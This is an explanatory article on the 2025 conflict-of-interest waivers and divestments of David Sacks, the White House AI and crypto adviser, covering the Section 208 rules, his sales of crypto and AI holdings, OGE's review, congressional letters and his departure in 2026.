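# The 2025 ethics waivers and divestments of David Sacks, White House adviser on AI and crypto

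## The conflict-of-interest law and Sacks's position under it

David Sacks is an American venture capitalist who advised President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. Trump announced the appointment on December 5, 2024. Sacks took the job part-time because he wanted to keep working at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded in 2017. He and Craft held stakes in companies whose value could rise or fall with the policies he would shape. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208 ("Section 208"), bars federal employees from official matters that affect their own financial interests unless an exception applies. In March 2025 the White House gave Sacks two written exceptions, or waivers. An 11-page memorandum dated March 5 covered the digital asset industry (the crypto waiver), and a 39-page memorandum dated March 31 covered the AI industry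 (the AI waiver). A New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), reported that both waivers described his remaining investments as "not so substantial" as to influence his government service.

Sacks's ties to Craft shaped his White House job. On the day of the announcement, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024) reported that he would not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, but would have to stay out of matters that could affect his holdings. Two weeks later, Fortune reported that the role had shrunk because Sacks did not want to divest from Craft or become a full-time official. Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated that account in a May 2025 Senate Banking Committee letter, which also cited a post in which Sacks confirmed that he wanted to spend half his time in Washington "guiding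 policy" and half in Silicon Valley. He still had substantial duties. On January 23, 2025, Trump made him chair of the President's Working Group on Digital Asset Markets, as Warren noted in an earlier Senate Banking Committee letter, *Letter to David Sacks*.

### What Section 208 prohibits

The prohibition, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, expressly covers special government employees, the category of temporary staff to which Sacks belonged, so working part-time and without pay did not exempt him. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five if it is willful. The law is preventive, so prosecutors need not show that the official made a bad decision or profited from it. The law's stated purpose in the Code of Federal Regulations includes protecting government from "actual or apparent conflicts of interests".

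The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees ethics rules for the executive branch, restates the offense in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Disqualifying financial interests*. An employee may not participate personally and substantially in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest, if the matter will have a direct and predictable effect on that interest. The offense requires all of these elements.

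Participation is personal when the employee takes part directly or actively supervises a subordinate who does. It is substantial when the involvement matters to the outcome, even if someone else makes the final decision. Knowing about a file or handling a peripheral administrative point is not enough. The statute's list of covered acts includes "recommendation" and "the rendering of advice", so although Sacks had no power to issue a regulation, recommending one to the president could be enough.

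Under the conflict-of-interest law, a financial interest is the potential for gain or loss from the government's action. It can come from stock, a salary, a debt or a share of a fund's profits.

The effect on that interest is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the gain or loss, even if the money arrives much later. The effect is not direct if it depends on speculative events, or if the action affects the investment only through the whole economy. An effect is predictable if there is a real possibility that it will happen. Its size doesn't have to be known, and a small gain counts as much as a large one. The size of the interest matters later, when an official decides whether to waive the conflict.

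### Why Craft's holdings counted as well as his own

Section 208 also treats an employee as having a conflict when certain others stand to gain from a matter. These include the employee's spouse, minor child or general partner, and any organization in which the employee serves as "officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee".

Venture capital firms raise money from outside investors, known as limited partners, and invest it in young companies. The general partners choose the investments and usually take a share of the profits. A September 2025 letter from Senator Warren and seven other members of Congress described Sacks as a general partner at Craft while he was working for the government. In that position, he could have a conflict of interest through his own investment in a company or through a claim on the profits of a Craft fund that had invested in it. Craft's own interest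 in the company also counted as his, even if he did not stand to gain personally.

In venture capital, "general partner" is sometimes only a job title, and the legal partnership may be a separate entity set up for each fund. That would make little difference to how the law treats Craft itself, since the law also covers firms that an official serves as an officer or employee. It could matter for the private investments of Sacks's colleagues, which the law attributes to him only if they were his general partners in the legal sense. The statute covered any "partner" until 1989, when Congress narrowed the term to "general partner".

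Sacks could not have resolved his conflicts of interest by selling his personal portfolio alone, because a company in Craft's portfolio could still disqualify him as long as he stayed at Craft.

### A contract, an industry rule and a broad policy

Section 208 applies only to government work that is a "particular matter", so it does not restrict an official's other work, however much money the official stands to make from it.

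Section 208 applies most clearly to matters with identified parties, such as a contract between an agency and one company. Lawsuits, license applications and investigations of a named firm also have identified parties.

Section 208 also applies to what OGE calls particular matters of general applicability, which focus on a discrete and identifiable class. A safety standard for trucks on interstate highways is one example, because it names no company but focuses on the businesses that operate trucks. Legislation and policymaking can also fall into this group if their focus is narrow enough.

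A change in how all taxpayers calculate depreciation affects a large and diverse group across many industries, so OGE does not treat it as a particular matter. An official who owns a factory may therefore work on it without a waiver.

The difficult distinction is between an industry rule and a broad policy, and a single initiative can include both. OGE gives the example of health care reform. A proposal to overhaul the whole system is broad policy, but a regulation that carries out one section of it by capping prescription drug prices is focused on pharmaceutical companies and is therefore a particular matter. Crypto regulation usually focuses on a recognizable industry, while AI policy is harder to classify. A plan to train the national workforce to use AI would look like broad policy, whereas an export rule for advanced AI chips would affect a fairly small set of manufacturers and buyers.

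Industry-wide matters were the core of Sacks's job. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI Crypto Czar* quotes the crypto waiver as covering "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", meaning matters that affect the industry as a whole rather than a single company.

### Recusal, divestment or waiver

An official with a conflict can stay out of the matter, give up the interest, or get permission to act despite it.

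Recusal, or staying out of a matter, costs an official no money and works well when conflicts affect only a small part of the job. An adviser on AI and crypto who recused himself from every matter affecting AI and crypto companies would have had little left to do.

Divestment removes the conflict if a buyer exists. Listed shares and Bitcoin can be sold in minutes, but selling stakes in private start-ups may take months, often requires other parties' consent, and may bring a poor price. Regular officials can defer capital gains tax on sales they make to comply with ethics rules, but the tax code excludes special government employees, who serve temporarily, from that relief.

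Section 208(b) allows several exceptions, and the Office of Government Ethics has used one of them to exempt whole categories of interest by regulation, such as diversified mutual funds and small holdings of publicly traded securities. A venture firm's stakes in private companies mostly fall outside those categories, so the White House used the individual waiver in Section 208(b)(1). To get this waiver, the employee must first tell the official responsible for the appointment about the matter and fully disclose the financial interest. That official must then determine in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably compromise the employee's work for the government. The employee must receive this determination before acting on the matter.

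The last requirement means that a waiver cannot excuse earlier work. Sacks started on or around January 20, 2025, about six weeks before the crypto waiver and ten weeks before the AI waiver. Before a waiver was in place, he could lawfully work on a particular matter only if it did not affect a disqualifying interest or if another exception applied.

Section 208(b)(3) sets a looser test for special government employees who serve on federal advisory committees. The appointing official may certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict, so a very large interest can pass if the person is valuable enough. That should not happen under (b)(1), which requires a finding about the interest and its likely effect on the employee, with need as only one consideration.

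### How an official judges whether an interest is substantial

OGE's guidance, section 2640.301 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Waivers issued pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(1)*, contains no ceiling in dollars or percentages. The responsible official may consider:

- the type of interest, such as stock, real estate or a job offer;
- whose interest it is and, if it is not the employee's own, how that person is related to the employee;
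- the dollar value of the disqualifying interest, meaning the amount that the employee might gain or lose through the matter;
- the value of the underlying holding, and its value in relation to the employee's total assets;
- the nature and importance of the employee's role, including how much discretion the employee has;
- the sensitivity of the matter;
- the need for the employee's services in it;
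- changes to the employee's duties that would reduce the likelihood of a reasonable person questioning the employee's integrity.

The two money factors, the value of the disqualifying interest and the value of the holding it comes from, are easy to confuse. Suppose an official owns $1 million of stock in a company, and a proposed rule would probably raise its price by 10 percent. The disqualifying interest is the $100,000 that the official might gain, not the $1 million holding. The holding is 1 percent of the official's total assets if they are worth $100 million, and half if they are worth $2 million.

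A wealthy official can hold a stake that is large in dollars but small as a share of assets. The regulation allows the approving official to consider both figures and does not specify which should count for more. Venture investments are harder to assess because a start-up stake can gain many times its current value, and a percentage based on today's valuation does not capture that. The remaining factors are mixed for someone in Sacks's position. His leading role, broad discretion and politically sensitive responsibilities weigh against a waiver, though his expertise could support a finding of need.

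### What being a special government employee changed

Congress created the category of special government employee in 1962 so that the government could draw on outside experts without making them give up their careers. It covers people whom an agency engages for temporary duties, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any period of 365 consecutive days. The agency estimates the days of service at the outset, and the person's status depends on that estimate.

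Work on any part of a day counts as a full day of service, under a rule President Kennedy set out in 1963. In 2005 the Defense Department proposed counting by the hour for a related 60-day limit, so that eight hours spread over several dates would make one day. The Department of Justice's *Days of Service by Special Government Employees* (2007) rejected the proposal and reaffirmed Kennedy's rule. The same rule applies to the 130-day limit. An adviser who worked one hour on each of 130 dates would reach the limit, whereas the Defense Department's method would have counted a little over 16 days. However, OGE does not count unpaid days on which the person performs only trivial tasks.

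Sacks planned to work half-time, or about 130 weekdays a year, which is almost exactly the limit. The plan left little room for government calls or emails on his days in California, and members of Congress later disputed his count. Mitchell reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) that his service ended in March 2026 when he reached 130 nonconsecutive days.

The status also affects outside pay. Section 209 of the same title generally prohibits anyone other than the government from paying a federal employee for government work, but it exempts special government employees. Warren and her colleagues argued in the U.S. Senate letter that only this designation allowed Sacks to keep working for Craft and drawing pay from it. That overstates Section 209, which also exempts anyone "serving without compensation", and Sacks took no government salary. The section also does not prohibit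 pay for genuine private work. Other ethics rules do restrict the outside earnings of full-time political appointees, so his part-time status still benefited him.

It also affected what the public could learn about his finances. Senior officials generally file OGE Form 278e, a public report that lists assets and their values in ranges. An agency must release the report on request within 30 days of receiving it, as the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2025) noted in a letter to OGE. Temporary employees who are unpaid or below the senior pay level generally file the confidential Form 450 instead. Ethics officials review that form, but the public cannot obtain it, and filers do not have to state what each asset is worth. In her May letter, Warren mixed up the two forms, asking OGE first to release Sacks's "278e" and then to seek his consent to publish his "confidential" form.

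The public can obtain a Section 208 waiver on request even when the employee's disclosure form is confidential, although the agency may withhold information exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. For Sacks, that made the two waiver memoranda the main official source on what he owned and had sold.

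## What the two waivers permitted and what was to be sold

The public record has more detail on the crypto waiver than on the AI waiver. Senator Warren's May 2025 Senate Banking Committee letter to OGE cites the crypto waiver page by page, and several news outlets reported the waiver's figures for what Sacks and Craft had sold and kept.

### The work that the crypto waiver allowed

David Warrington, the White House counsel, wrote on the first page of the waiver that Sacks could work on "certain particular matters regarding regulation and policy" in the digital asset industry, including cryptocurrency and blockchain. The sentence that grants the waiver, which The Lever quoted, covers "any conflict of interest" in particular matters of general applicability concerning that industry.

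Sacks could therefore help write a rule for all crypto exchanges and advise on a bill to regulate stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The main stablecoin bill in Congress that spring was the GENIUS Act. *Trump's Crypto Conflicts of Interest* (Canter, Eisen and colleagues, 2025) argued that the bill was focused enough to count as a particular matter. If so, Sacks needed a waiver to work on it while he and Craft held stakes in companies it would affect.

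The waiver does not cover matters that involve specific parties. On March 6, the day after the waiver was dated, Trump signed an order creating a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, which Sacks said the government would fund with coins seized in criminal and civil cases. Advice on the rules for such a reserve would affect the industry in general, while a contract to store the coins would involve a particular company. BitGo, a Craft portfolio company, stores digital assets for clients, so the waiver would not have let Sacks help decide whether to hire it.

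The Lever called the document a "blanket ethics waiver". That is fair as to subject matter, since the waiver covered a whole industry, but it did not extend to lawsuits, license applications or contracts.

An industry-wide rule can still be worth more to a company than a single contract. Canter and colleagues cited World Liberty Financial, a crypto company partly owned by an entity affiliated with Trump and his family. On March 25 the company announced that BitGo would hold the reserves behind its planned stablecoin. A law that encouraged dollar stablecoins could bring BitGo more business of this kind, and Sacks could work on that law because it applied to the whole industry.

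According to Warren's letter, Warrington acknowledged on page 6 of the memorandum that Sacks would be able to affect the value of his own investments. The waiver depended on the finding that those investments were too small a part of his wealth to influence him.

### Crypto assets that Sacks and Craft had already sold

Sacks and Craft together sold more than $200 million in digital assets and related investments. Warrington attributed at least $85 million of that directly to Sacks, according to NBC New York's *David Sacks sold $200 million in crypto-related holdings*, a CNBC report on the memorandum.

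People often treated the $200 million figure as his alone. The headline of Weiss (2025), *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, attributed the whole portfolio to him, and Sacks said on his podcast, *All-In*, that he had sold roughly $200 million in crypto. Subtracting the smaller figure from the larger leaves about $115 million for Craft, although both figures are minimums and the exact split is unknown.

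The completed sales were mostly of assets with a ready market. NBC New York listed these:

- all of the liquid cryptocurrency that Sacks and Craft held, including Bitcoin, Ether and Solana;
- Sacks's direct holding in the Bitwise 10 Crypto Index Fund, which holds a basket of cryptocurrencies;
- shares in Coinbase, a crypto exchange, and Robinhood, an online brokerage.

Sacks and Craft sold their cryptocurrency before Trump's inauguration on January 20, according to the memorandum, as reported in *David Sacks and Craft Ventures Sell $200,000,000 Worth of Crypto-Related Investments* (Dolor, 2025). Sacks had said the same in a post on X in early March. That month, Trump announced that a national reserve would include several cryptocurrencies, among them Solana, and critics accused Sacks of boosting his own portfolio. If he had sold by January 20, he no longer owned the coins when Trump named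 them.

Craft also had a position in Bitwise, which runs the index fund. It gave up that position before the new administration began, according to CoinDesk's *David Sacks Quietly Divested From Crypto Company* (2025).

### Sales that were still under way

Sacks had begun to sell his limited partner interests in about 90 venture capital funds by the time Warrington wrote the memorandum. Many of these were not crypto funds, but Warrington wrote that Sacks was selling "out of an abundance of caution" because the managers might choose to invest in digital assets later. A limited partner generally cannot stop a manager from doing so, and may learn of the investment only afterwards.

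These sales are slow because the seller has to find a buyer who will take over any remaining promises to put money into the fund, and the fund's managers usually have to approve the transfer. An official can find a buyer and agree on a price months before the deal closes.

Some of the interests were in funds run by Sequoia, a large venture capital firm. Warren's letter refers to a footnote in which Warrington anticipated that the price of these interests would become fixed, and she asked OGE whether that had happened. If the price was fixed, any later rise in the funds' value would benefit the buyer, and a crypto policy could change what Sacks received only by causing the sale to fail. If the price could still change, he kept a financial stake in the funds' value until the sale closed.

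Dolor reported that Sacks had already disposed of his interests in two crypto-focused funds, Multicoin Capital and Blockchain Capital, while NBC New York reported that he had only begun to. The reports may differ because a fund interest can be under contract for sale but not yet transferred. Section 208 could still apply until the sale closed.

Another footnote identified three digital asset holdings that Sacks was "in the process of divesting" on March 5. They appear to be the small group of holdings that NBC New York described as worth less than 0.1 percent of his total investment assets. Warrington called their sale "certain and imminent". He could treat them as harmless both because they were very small and because Sacks would soon be rid of them. Two months later, Warren was still asking OGE whether the sales were complete.

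The 0.1 percent figure covers only the remaining crypto holdings that Sacks was about to sell. The stakes he planned to keep were worth more than 35 times as much.

### Crypto investments that Sacks kept

Sacks kept shares in private digital-asset companies through Craft. Warrington valued the shares at under 3.8 percent of Sacks's total investment assets.

Two companies accounted for nearly all of this. Canter and colleagues gave the BitGo stake as 2.468 percent of Sacks's investment assets, and Weiss put Sacks's stake in Lightning Labs, which develops software for the Bitcoin network, at about 1.1 percent. Together they total almost 3.6 percent, leaving roughly 0.2 percent for everything else in the category. That remainder would include Chia Network, a blockchain developer, and Dapper Labs, which makes blockchain games, both of which Dolor named.

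Sacks could not readily sell his private stakes, which helps explain why he kept them after selling his Bitcoin. This did not reduce the conflict, because an owner who cannot sell remains exposed to every policy that affects the company. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) dates Craft's exit from BitGo to 2026, so that stake lasted beyond his first year in the job.

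Warrington justified the private stakes mainly by their small size. According to Warren's summary, he used the small percentage to reach the legal conclusion that the interest was "not so substantial" as to affect Sacks's service. Warrington also cited the earlier sales as "significant steps to minimize potential conflicts of interest". Those sales reduced what Sacks could gain from crypto policy and are evidence that Sacks took the problem seriously. They do not show whether the remaining stakes were small enough, because Section 208 applies to what an official still owns.

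The percentages also measure only part of the conflict, because they compare Sacks's own share of each investment with his wealth. Section 208 treated Craft's interest as his too, including the part that belonged to other people, so the waiver had to cover a larger interest than the one counted in the 3.8 percent.

Sacks kept two other investments with some connection to crypto. The Beldore Fund is an exchange fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors in an exchange fund contribute shares that have risen in value and receive a portion of a diversified pool, which lets them spread their risk without an immediate tax bill. AL Venture is a platform for venture capital investing. Warren wrote that both invested in digital assets or might later do so.

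OGE's exemption for diversified mutual funds covers most index funds that ordinary savers own, but not private partnerships. Exchange funds are usually private partnerships, which is probably why the waiver included Beldore, a stock index exchange fund. Any crypto exposure through Beldore would have been indirect and spread among hundreds of companies. AL Venture's exposure was less predictable because a venture platform can invest in new crypto companies at any time. The same risk led Sacks to sell his interests in the 90 funds.

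The 3.8 percent figure covers the private company stakes. Warren asked OGE for a combined percentage that would include Beldore, AL Venture and any other crypto investments. Craft also remained an investor in some other funds that held digital assets, according to NBC New York.

Warrington also justified leniency across the whole arrangement on the grounds that Congress had set looser conflict rules for special government employees on the understanding that they would serve "on a temporary basis". In its September 2025 letter, Senator Warren's office cited this passage to argue that Sacks would undermine that understanding if he worked more than 130 days.

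### The AI waiver

Loizos (2025) reported in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* that the AI waiver let Sacks shape federal AI policy while keeping financial stakes in the industry. He was to give up the investments most exposed to that policy but could keep a much larger number of others.

Sacks was to sell stakes in "foundational AI companies and hyperscalers", according to Axios, which gave xAI and Meta as examples. Foundational AI companies train the large, general-purpose models that other businesses use to build products. Hyperscalers run very large networks of data centers. xAI was Elon Musk's AI company, and Meta owns Facebook and develops its own models. The public radio station Michigan Public (2025) also listed Amazon, which rents computing power to other companies, among the stakes Sacks gave up.

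This division makes practical sense because federal decisions on advanced chips, data centers and the regulation of powerful models most directly affect the companies that build and run those models. A start-up that uses someone else's model to sort invoices has less at stake in most of these decisions, but it can still gain a great deal if the government decides not to regulate AI products or if federal agencies start buying them.

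Sacks and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public. The New York Times counted 449 AI companies among 708 technology investments, and TechCrunch repeated the count in *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. The newspaper's investigation, *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*, questioned his filings' classification of 438 holdings as software or hardware companies. Craft's portfolio included Anduril, a defense contractor, and Replit, whose AI tools write software, according to Revolving Door Project's profile.

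Vultron, another Craft investment, makes AI tools that help companies prepare bids for federal contracts. A waiver limited to matters of general applicability, like the one for crypto, would not cover an agency's decision to buy Vultron's software, because that decision would involve a named party. A government-wide policy on how contractors may use AI would be a general matter because it would affect a class of businesses, though it could be worth more to Vultron than the sale.

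The accounts of the AI sales do not agree on how far they had got:

- In June 2025, Axios described Sacks as "apparently divesting" his stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta.
- In July, Loizos reported that he had sold his position in xAI.
- In November, TechCrunch wrote that the two waivers declared he "would sell" most of his crypto and AI assets.
- In December, Michigan Public reported that he had given up Amazon, Meta and xAI.

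The Times investigation had instead reported that the waivers described him as having sold or being in the process of selling most of these assets. Under Section 208, a promise to sell leaves the whole interest in place. A sale in progress may leave some or all of it, depending on whether the price is fixed, and only a completed sale removes it.

The reports are consistent if Sacks was still selling some AI stakes on March 31 and finished later. The Times found that his public filings did not give the dates of his sales or the value of his remaining AI and crypto investments. The filings therefore do not show whether he still owned a given stake when he worked on a policy that affected it.

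### New investments by Craft

Craft kept investing while Sacks was in government, and each new crypto or AI investment could create a new conflict. A waiver under Section 208(b)(1) requires the employee to disclose the interest first, so a finding about the investments Sacks held in March 2025 would not obviously cover a company Craft bought into that summer.

A person close to Sacks told Loizos that Craft had to submit every AI and crypto deal to White House ethics officials for approval. The person suggested that the work of getting each one approved made small deals and investments through other funds impractical. If this account is accurate, the requirement substantially restricted a firm that specialized in technology, and would have let the White House object before Sacks acquired a new interest.

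The claim comes from one anonymous source with a reason to present the arrangement favorably. It also leaves unclear whether the officials compared each deal with Sacks's government work or only recorded it. In her May letter, Warren asked OGE whether Sacks or any of his funds had acquired further interests in digital assets since March 5.

Vultron announced in July 2025 that it had raised $22 million and named Craft as a key investor, describing it as the firm co-founded by the White House AI adviser. A source close to the company told Loizos that Craft had invested before Sacks joined the government, which would make the stake an existing holding. The announcement still used his government position to promote the company.

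### Tax on the sales

A regular official who sells property to comply with ethics rules can defer the tax only by obtaining a certificate of divestiture before the sale. In the certificate, OGE identifies the specific property and confirms that selling it is reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest law.

Under Section 1043 of the tax code (26 U.S.C. 1043), an official with a certificate of divestiture can defer tax on a sale by putting the proceeds into U.S. government securities or an approved diversified fund within 60 days. The official then owes the tax when selling the replacement investment. If an official bought shares for $1 million and sold them for $5 million, the federal tax on the $4 million gain would be $800,000 at a 20 percent rate. With a certificate, the official can reinvest the full $5 million and pay no tax yet. The replacement keeps the original $1 million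 cost for tax purposes, so the gain remains taxable later.

Sacks could not use this relief, because Section 1043 expressly excludes special government employees. His sales before January 20 would not have qualified either, because he did not yet work for the government. Craft was also ineligible, because the section covers individual officials, their spouses and dependent children, and certain trustees, but not an official's business.

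Sacks therefore did not use a certificate of divestiture to sell his crypto or AI holdings tax-free. The $85 million attributed to him was the value of what he sold, and his tax would have depended on how much of that was profit.

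## Who approved the waivers and what checks applied

David Warrington, the White House counsel, granted the crypto waiver in his own name. "I am granting you a waiver," he wrote to Sacks, as quoted by The Lever. The White House Counsel's office also issued the AI waiver. Section 208 leaves the decision to the official responsible for the appointment, so it was normal for the White House to rule on its own adviser's conflicts.

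Under this arrangement, a lawyer who worked for Trump decided whether another Trump adviser's investments were too large. Kathleen Clark, a professor of government ethics law at Washington University, reviewed the crypto waiver and told Loizos it was the work of "a lawyer in the White House Counsel's office doing Trump's bidding". She was objecting partly to the statute, under which the same office would decide almost any White House aide's waiver.

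### Why the White House did not need OGE's approval

OGE did not issue either of the two memoranda, though some press accounts described them as OGE documents. OGE receives copies of the waivers that other agencies grant and posts them online, which may explain the mistake.

An agency must consult OGE before granting a waiver when practicable, but it does not have to follow OGE's advice. Warrington wrote on page 3 of the crypto waiver that "ultimately, the waiver decision is within the sound discretion of the agency". Warren quoted that sentence in her May 2025 Senate Banking Committee letter.

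Agencies can sometimes grant waivers without the required consultation. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the Interior Department gave its chief information officer, Paul McInerny, a waiver under the same provision without first consulting the Office of Government Ethics (OGE). In an email released by OGE, Maura Leary, the acting chief of its ethics law branch, told the department that its decision was "certainly appropriate", because her office could not review waivers until its funding resumed. OGE would review, file and post the waiver afterwards.

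Trump fired OGE's Senate-confirmed director in February 2025, about a month before the crypto waiver. Warren wrote that no president had done so before. By May the acting director was Jamieson Greer, who was also Trump's trade representative, a senior member of the administration whose ethics OGE oversees. The firing made it riskier for OGE to resist the White House, though it does not prove that OGE's staff softened their advice on Sacks.

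### The emails between OGE and the White House

OGE later released its emails with the White House about Sacks under the Freedom of Information Act. The emails confirm that the White House consulted OGE on both waivers. The crypto waiver was already nine days old when OGE received the second draft, so that draft must have been for the AI waiver.

| Step (all in 2025) | Crypto waiver | AI waiver |
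|---|---|---|
| Draft reached OGE | February 27 | March 14 |
| OGE responded | February 28, with comments | March 17, with questions |
| Later contact | March 4, proposal for a call with Sacks's team | March 31, White House reported accepting all suggested changes |
| Date on the waiver | March 5 | March 31 |

OGE responded to each draft within one working day. The crypto review took six days from the first draft to the finished waiver, and the AI review took 17. A proposal for a call the day before the crypto waiver suggests that some points were still open, but it does not show that the call took place.

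The dates show that OGE had a chance to influence both documents, but redactions hide the substance of its advice. It is unclear whether OGE questioned the central finding that Sacks's remaining interests were too small to matter. The changes the White House accepted on March 31 could have been corrections to the wording or demands for further sales.

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) has sometimes stated its position more plainly. In March 2017, White House ethics lawyer Christopher Swartz wrote that the White House had adopted OGE's changes to a draft waiver for Rene Augustine, and asked OGE to confirm that it had no objection. Rachel Dowell of OGE replied, "OGE does not object to the issuance of this waiver." No such reply is visible in the emails about Sacks, though a redaction might cover one. The White House did not need one to proceed.

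Sacks's spokeswoman said that OGE determined what he should sell. The emails show only that OGE commented on the drafts and that the White House, which decided whether to accept OGE's suggestions, adopted them for at least the AI waiver. Those suggestions may have included sales. OGE's review of the drafts cannot explain the sales of Bitcoin and other coins, because Sacks and Craft had completed them before January 20, more than five weeks before OGE received the first draft. The spokeswoman could be right about those sales only if OGE had advised him earlier.

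### Why reports date the AI waiver differently

The AI waiver is dated March 31, but it appeared online only 74 days later, on June 13, as Axios (2025) reported the next day. Loizos wrote that the White House issued the AI waiver in June, which is when it became public, while *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* placed both waivers in March.

A waiver cannot excuse earlier work, so one granted in June would not have covered Sacks's AI work in April and May. If he received the memorandum on the date written on it, the waiver did cover that work, but for ten weeks outsiders could not check which investments he was keeping while he advised on AI policy.

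The crypto waiver became public much sooner, and CNBC was reporting its contents by March 14.

### The lawmakers' letters

Warren first wrote to Sacks on March 6, the day after the date on the crypto waiver and the day before he was to chair a White House crypto summit. She evidently did not know about the waiver, since she asked in her letter whether he had received one (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She also requested copies of any waivers and a list of the matters from which he had recused himself.

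Warren also asked for the exact dates when Sacks sold his Bitcoin, Ether and Solana and when Craft left Bitwise. Prices had briefly soared on March 2, when Trump named five cryptocurrencies for the national reserve. Those five were Bitwise's largest holdings at the end of January. Craft's website listed Bitwise as a current investment until March 4, when the firm updated it to show an exit in January. Dated sale records could have shown whether anyone at Craft had profited from the jump. She also asked who had known of the announcement in advance and whether any of them had bought the coins in the preceding weeks.

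She set a deadline of March 14, and in May she wrote that Sacks had failed to respond. By then the crypto waiver had resolved her question of whether he had one. It dated his coin sales to before the inauguration but did not provide the transaction records she had requested.

Her second letter, sent to OGE on May 5, contained 11 questions. She asked whether and when the White House had consulted the agency, what OGE had recommended and whether the White House had followed the recommendation. She also asked for the facts behind Warrington's finding, including the total value of Sacks's investments, without which nobody outside the government could convert the waiver's percentages into dollars. Warren also asked how OGE would weigh the sensitivity of crypto policy, one of the factors in its own regulation, and whether Sacks's work for Craft conflicted with his government job. On these questions,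 the released emails show only whether and when the White House consulted OGE and, in part, whether it followed the agency's advice.

Eight members of Congress sent Sacks the third letter on September 17. The signatories were Senators Warren, Chris Van Hollen, Richard Blumenthal, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders, and Representatives Melanie Stansbury, Betty McCollum and Rashida Tlaib. They suspected that Sacks had exceeded the 130-day limit, and asked for a list of every day he had worked and the name of the person counting them. They also asked whether he took meetings or answered official emails while in California, and gave him until October 1 to reply.

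Neither OGE nor Sacks appears to have published a reply to the later letters. The signatories had little means of forcing one because their party was in the minority in both chambers, and minority members generally cannot issue subpoenas on their own.

### The dispute over Sacks's days

According to the September U.S. Senate letter, Sacks would have reached the 130-day limit on May 29 if he had worked every calendar day from January 20, or on July 25 if he had worked only on business days. The period from January 20 to July 25 included 135 weekdays, five of which were federal holidays.

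Both dates are based on the assumption that he worked for the government every business day. Craft had already told the San Francisco Standard that he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House told the newspaper that it counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto czar.

The White House was right that days without government work do not count toward the limit, however long the appointment lasts. By September 17 there had been 167 business days. Sacks would have used about 84 days if he had worked on half of them, about 100 if he had worked three days a week, and about 134 if he had worked four, which would have put him over the limit.

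Because part of a day counts as a full one, where Sacks spent those days matters less than Craft's answer implied. Government work from California could push the count for an evenly divided schedule well above half, which is why the lawmakers asked about calls and emails outside Washington. They also cited a Semafor report that a White House colleague had said Sacks had "no intention of leaving".

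Working more than 130 days would not automatically have ended his special status, which depended on the White House's initial estimate. That estimate would be harder to defend if nobody believed it, or if the White House kept renewing it despite the number of days he had actually worked.

The waivers made the count more important because Warrington permitted Sacks to work on crypto matters "as a special government employee". Regular employees can also receive waivers under Section 208(b)(1), but if Sacks had lost his special status, the White House would have had to consider whether his existing waiver still covered him.

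The SEER Act, a pending bill, would tighten the ethics rules for special government employees. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Sacks's departure and his later role

Sacks announced on Bloomberg Television on March 26, 2026, that his time as a special government employee had ended. Nandita Bose of Reuters reported that he was stepping down as AI and crypto czar, and an administration official confirmed it to Mitchell. Bose also noted that earlier that month he had urged the United States to get out of its war with Iran, a rare public call from a prominent administration figure, but she did not link this to his departure.

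The stated reason is plausible, but it does not settle the earlier dispute. Sacks left 14 months after he started, and the 130-day limit applies to any 365-day period. If he worked 130 days over the whole 14 months, he averaged a little over two days a week. If he worked 130 days in the final year alone, he averaged about half of all business days, as he had originally planned, in addition to his work in the first two months. A dated list of his working days would show which is correct and whether he exceeded the limit in any earlier 365-day period.

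Sacks moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee of industry and academic experts that he co-chairs with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Trump appointed its first members on March 25, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). The members include the chief executives of Nvidia and Meta and, according to the American Institute of Physics, Coinbase co-founder Fred Ehrsam.

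Trump's January 2025 executive order re-establishing the council had already made Kratsios and Sacks its co-chairs, according to Zeitzer (2026) in *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology*. Zeitzer gave Sacks's title in the order as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Warren had addressed her March 2025 letter to Sacks as the council's chair. If the order tied his seat to the advisor post, Trump would have needed another basis for keeping him on the council after he left that post.

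An early Fox Business report, *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, cited an unnamed senior adviser to the president as saying that Sacks would continue as czar while taking on broader issues. Sacks's own statement on March 26 is better evidence, and it indicates that he had left that job. But he still has influence. He told Bloomberg that he would keep helping to advance Trump's AI policy framework, and in September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

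No waiver for his work on the council appears to be public. He may need one, because Section 208 covers recommendations and the council's main function is to make them. If he serves there as a special government employee, as outside members of such committees usually do, he could rely on an exemption or a waiver. OGE's regulations exempt some conflicts that come from a committee member's outside job, provided that the matter affects the employer only as part of a class. That exemption could cover his salary from Craft, but not any shares he owns. The White House could waive conflicts from his investments under the looser test for advisory committee members in Section 208(b)(3).

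The 2025 waivers would cover at most part of the new job. They concern digital assets and AI, but the council advises on science and technology in general, and its members include the heads of a nuclear power company and a fusion start-up. If Craft owned a stake in an energy company, neither waiver would let Sacks advise on a policy focused on that company's industry.

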